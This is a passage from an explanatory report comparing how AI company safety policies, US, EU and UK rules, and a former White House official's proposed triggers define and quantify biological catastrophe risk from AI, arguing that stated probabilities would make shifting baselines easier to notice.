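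Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two biological thresholds. The lower one covers models that could give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and it has no reference date. The upper one covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. For the upper threshold, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

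The policy recommends that companies make "a strong argument" that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't define "significantly" with a number. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic says it can't promise to follow all its recommendations for the industry if others don't, though it has committed to keep its existing level of protection against biological misuse whatever competitors do.

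Anthropic separates the total risk from its own contribution more clearly than OpenAI does. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. It uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own contribution is small. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report themselves, but if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

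Thresholds written in words can be hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as admitting in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower threshold. Anthropic also said that "many models already" gave the kind of help described in the upper threshold, if that threshold was read literally. It revised the upper threshold the following month.

Anthropic also states its risk ratings in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that two of the four ratings had worsened but neither was above "low". A reader can't tell whether "low" means a risk of 0.01% or 1% a year.

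Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to a measure of risk. It applies when a model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it doesn't quantify that harm.

### What governments ask for

Officials must assign each scenario in the UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats, to one of five probability bands, including 0.2% to 1% and 1% to 5%. Righetti's estimates for attacks by individuals are 0.15% a year without more capable AI and 1.0% with it. Over two years these become 0.3% and 2%, and over five years 0.7% and 4.9%. Over either period, the estimate with more capable AI is one band higher. His figures are for the whole world, so they would need adjusting to exclude epidemics that never affect Britain.

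The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate in words. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar law in California. The document notes that the company's own separate framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI could judge the same model by two definitions.

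Laws in California and New York set a much lower threshold for harm. Anterola and colleagues report that these laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The suspected attack in Rhodesia in the 1970s, which killed at least 82 people, would meet that threshold. A baseline for epidemics that kill 100,000 people is therefore wrong for judging risk under these laws. The laws also set no maximum probability for such harm.

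In October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi (2026) objects in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

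Panjabi proposes agreeing in advance on triggers, each paired with an action. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, the national security adviser asked him whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unusual increase, and advised waiting.

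Panjabi suggests three triggers for AI:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. The paired action is independent testing of models before release.
- A dangerous genetic sequence designed by AI turns up at a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory. The action is to require ways of tracing such designs.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The action is to expand screening by suppliers and laboratories.

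Triggers let officials act on an observed event without agreeing on its yearly probability, but officials still have to agree on what "substantially" means. Some of the actions, such as independent testing, are also needed before the trigger, because testing is one of the main ways anyone would discover that AI had started to replace expert judgement.

Few of these rules and proposals require a stated probability:

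| Rule or proposal | What it assesses | Stated probability required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Capability compared with the tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Capability, partly compared with AI models of 2023 | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Added expected harm | No |
| California and New York laws | Contribution to a harm above a set size | No |
| UK National Risk Register | Probability and impact of a scenario | Yes, as a band |
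| EU code of practice | Probability and severity of harm | An estimate, but words are enough |
| Panjabi's triggers | Observed events | No |
| Murray and colleagues' method | Estimated harm compared with a world without AI | Yes |

Requiring companies to give numbers makes a moving baseline easier to notice. A company could rate its risk "low" every year while the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it had to publish a range each year, measured from the same starting point, outsiders could see the total growing and ask why. The requirement wouldn't make the estimates accurate, and a company could still choose a number that suited it.
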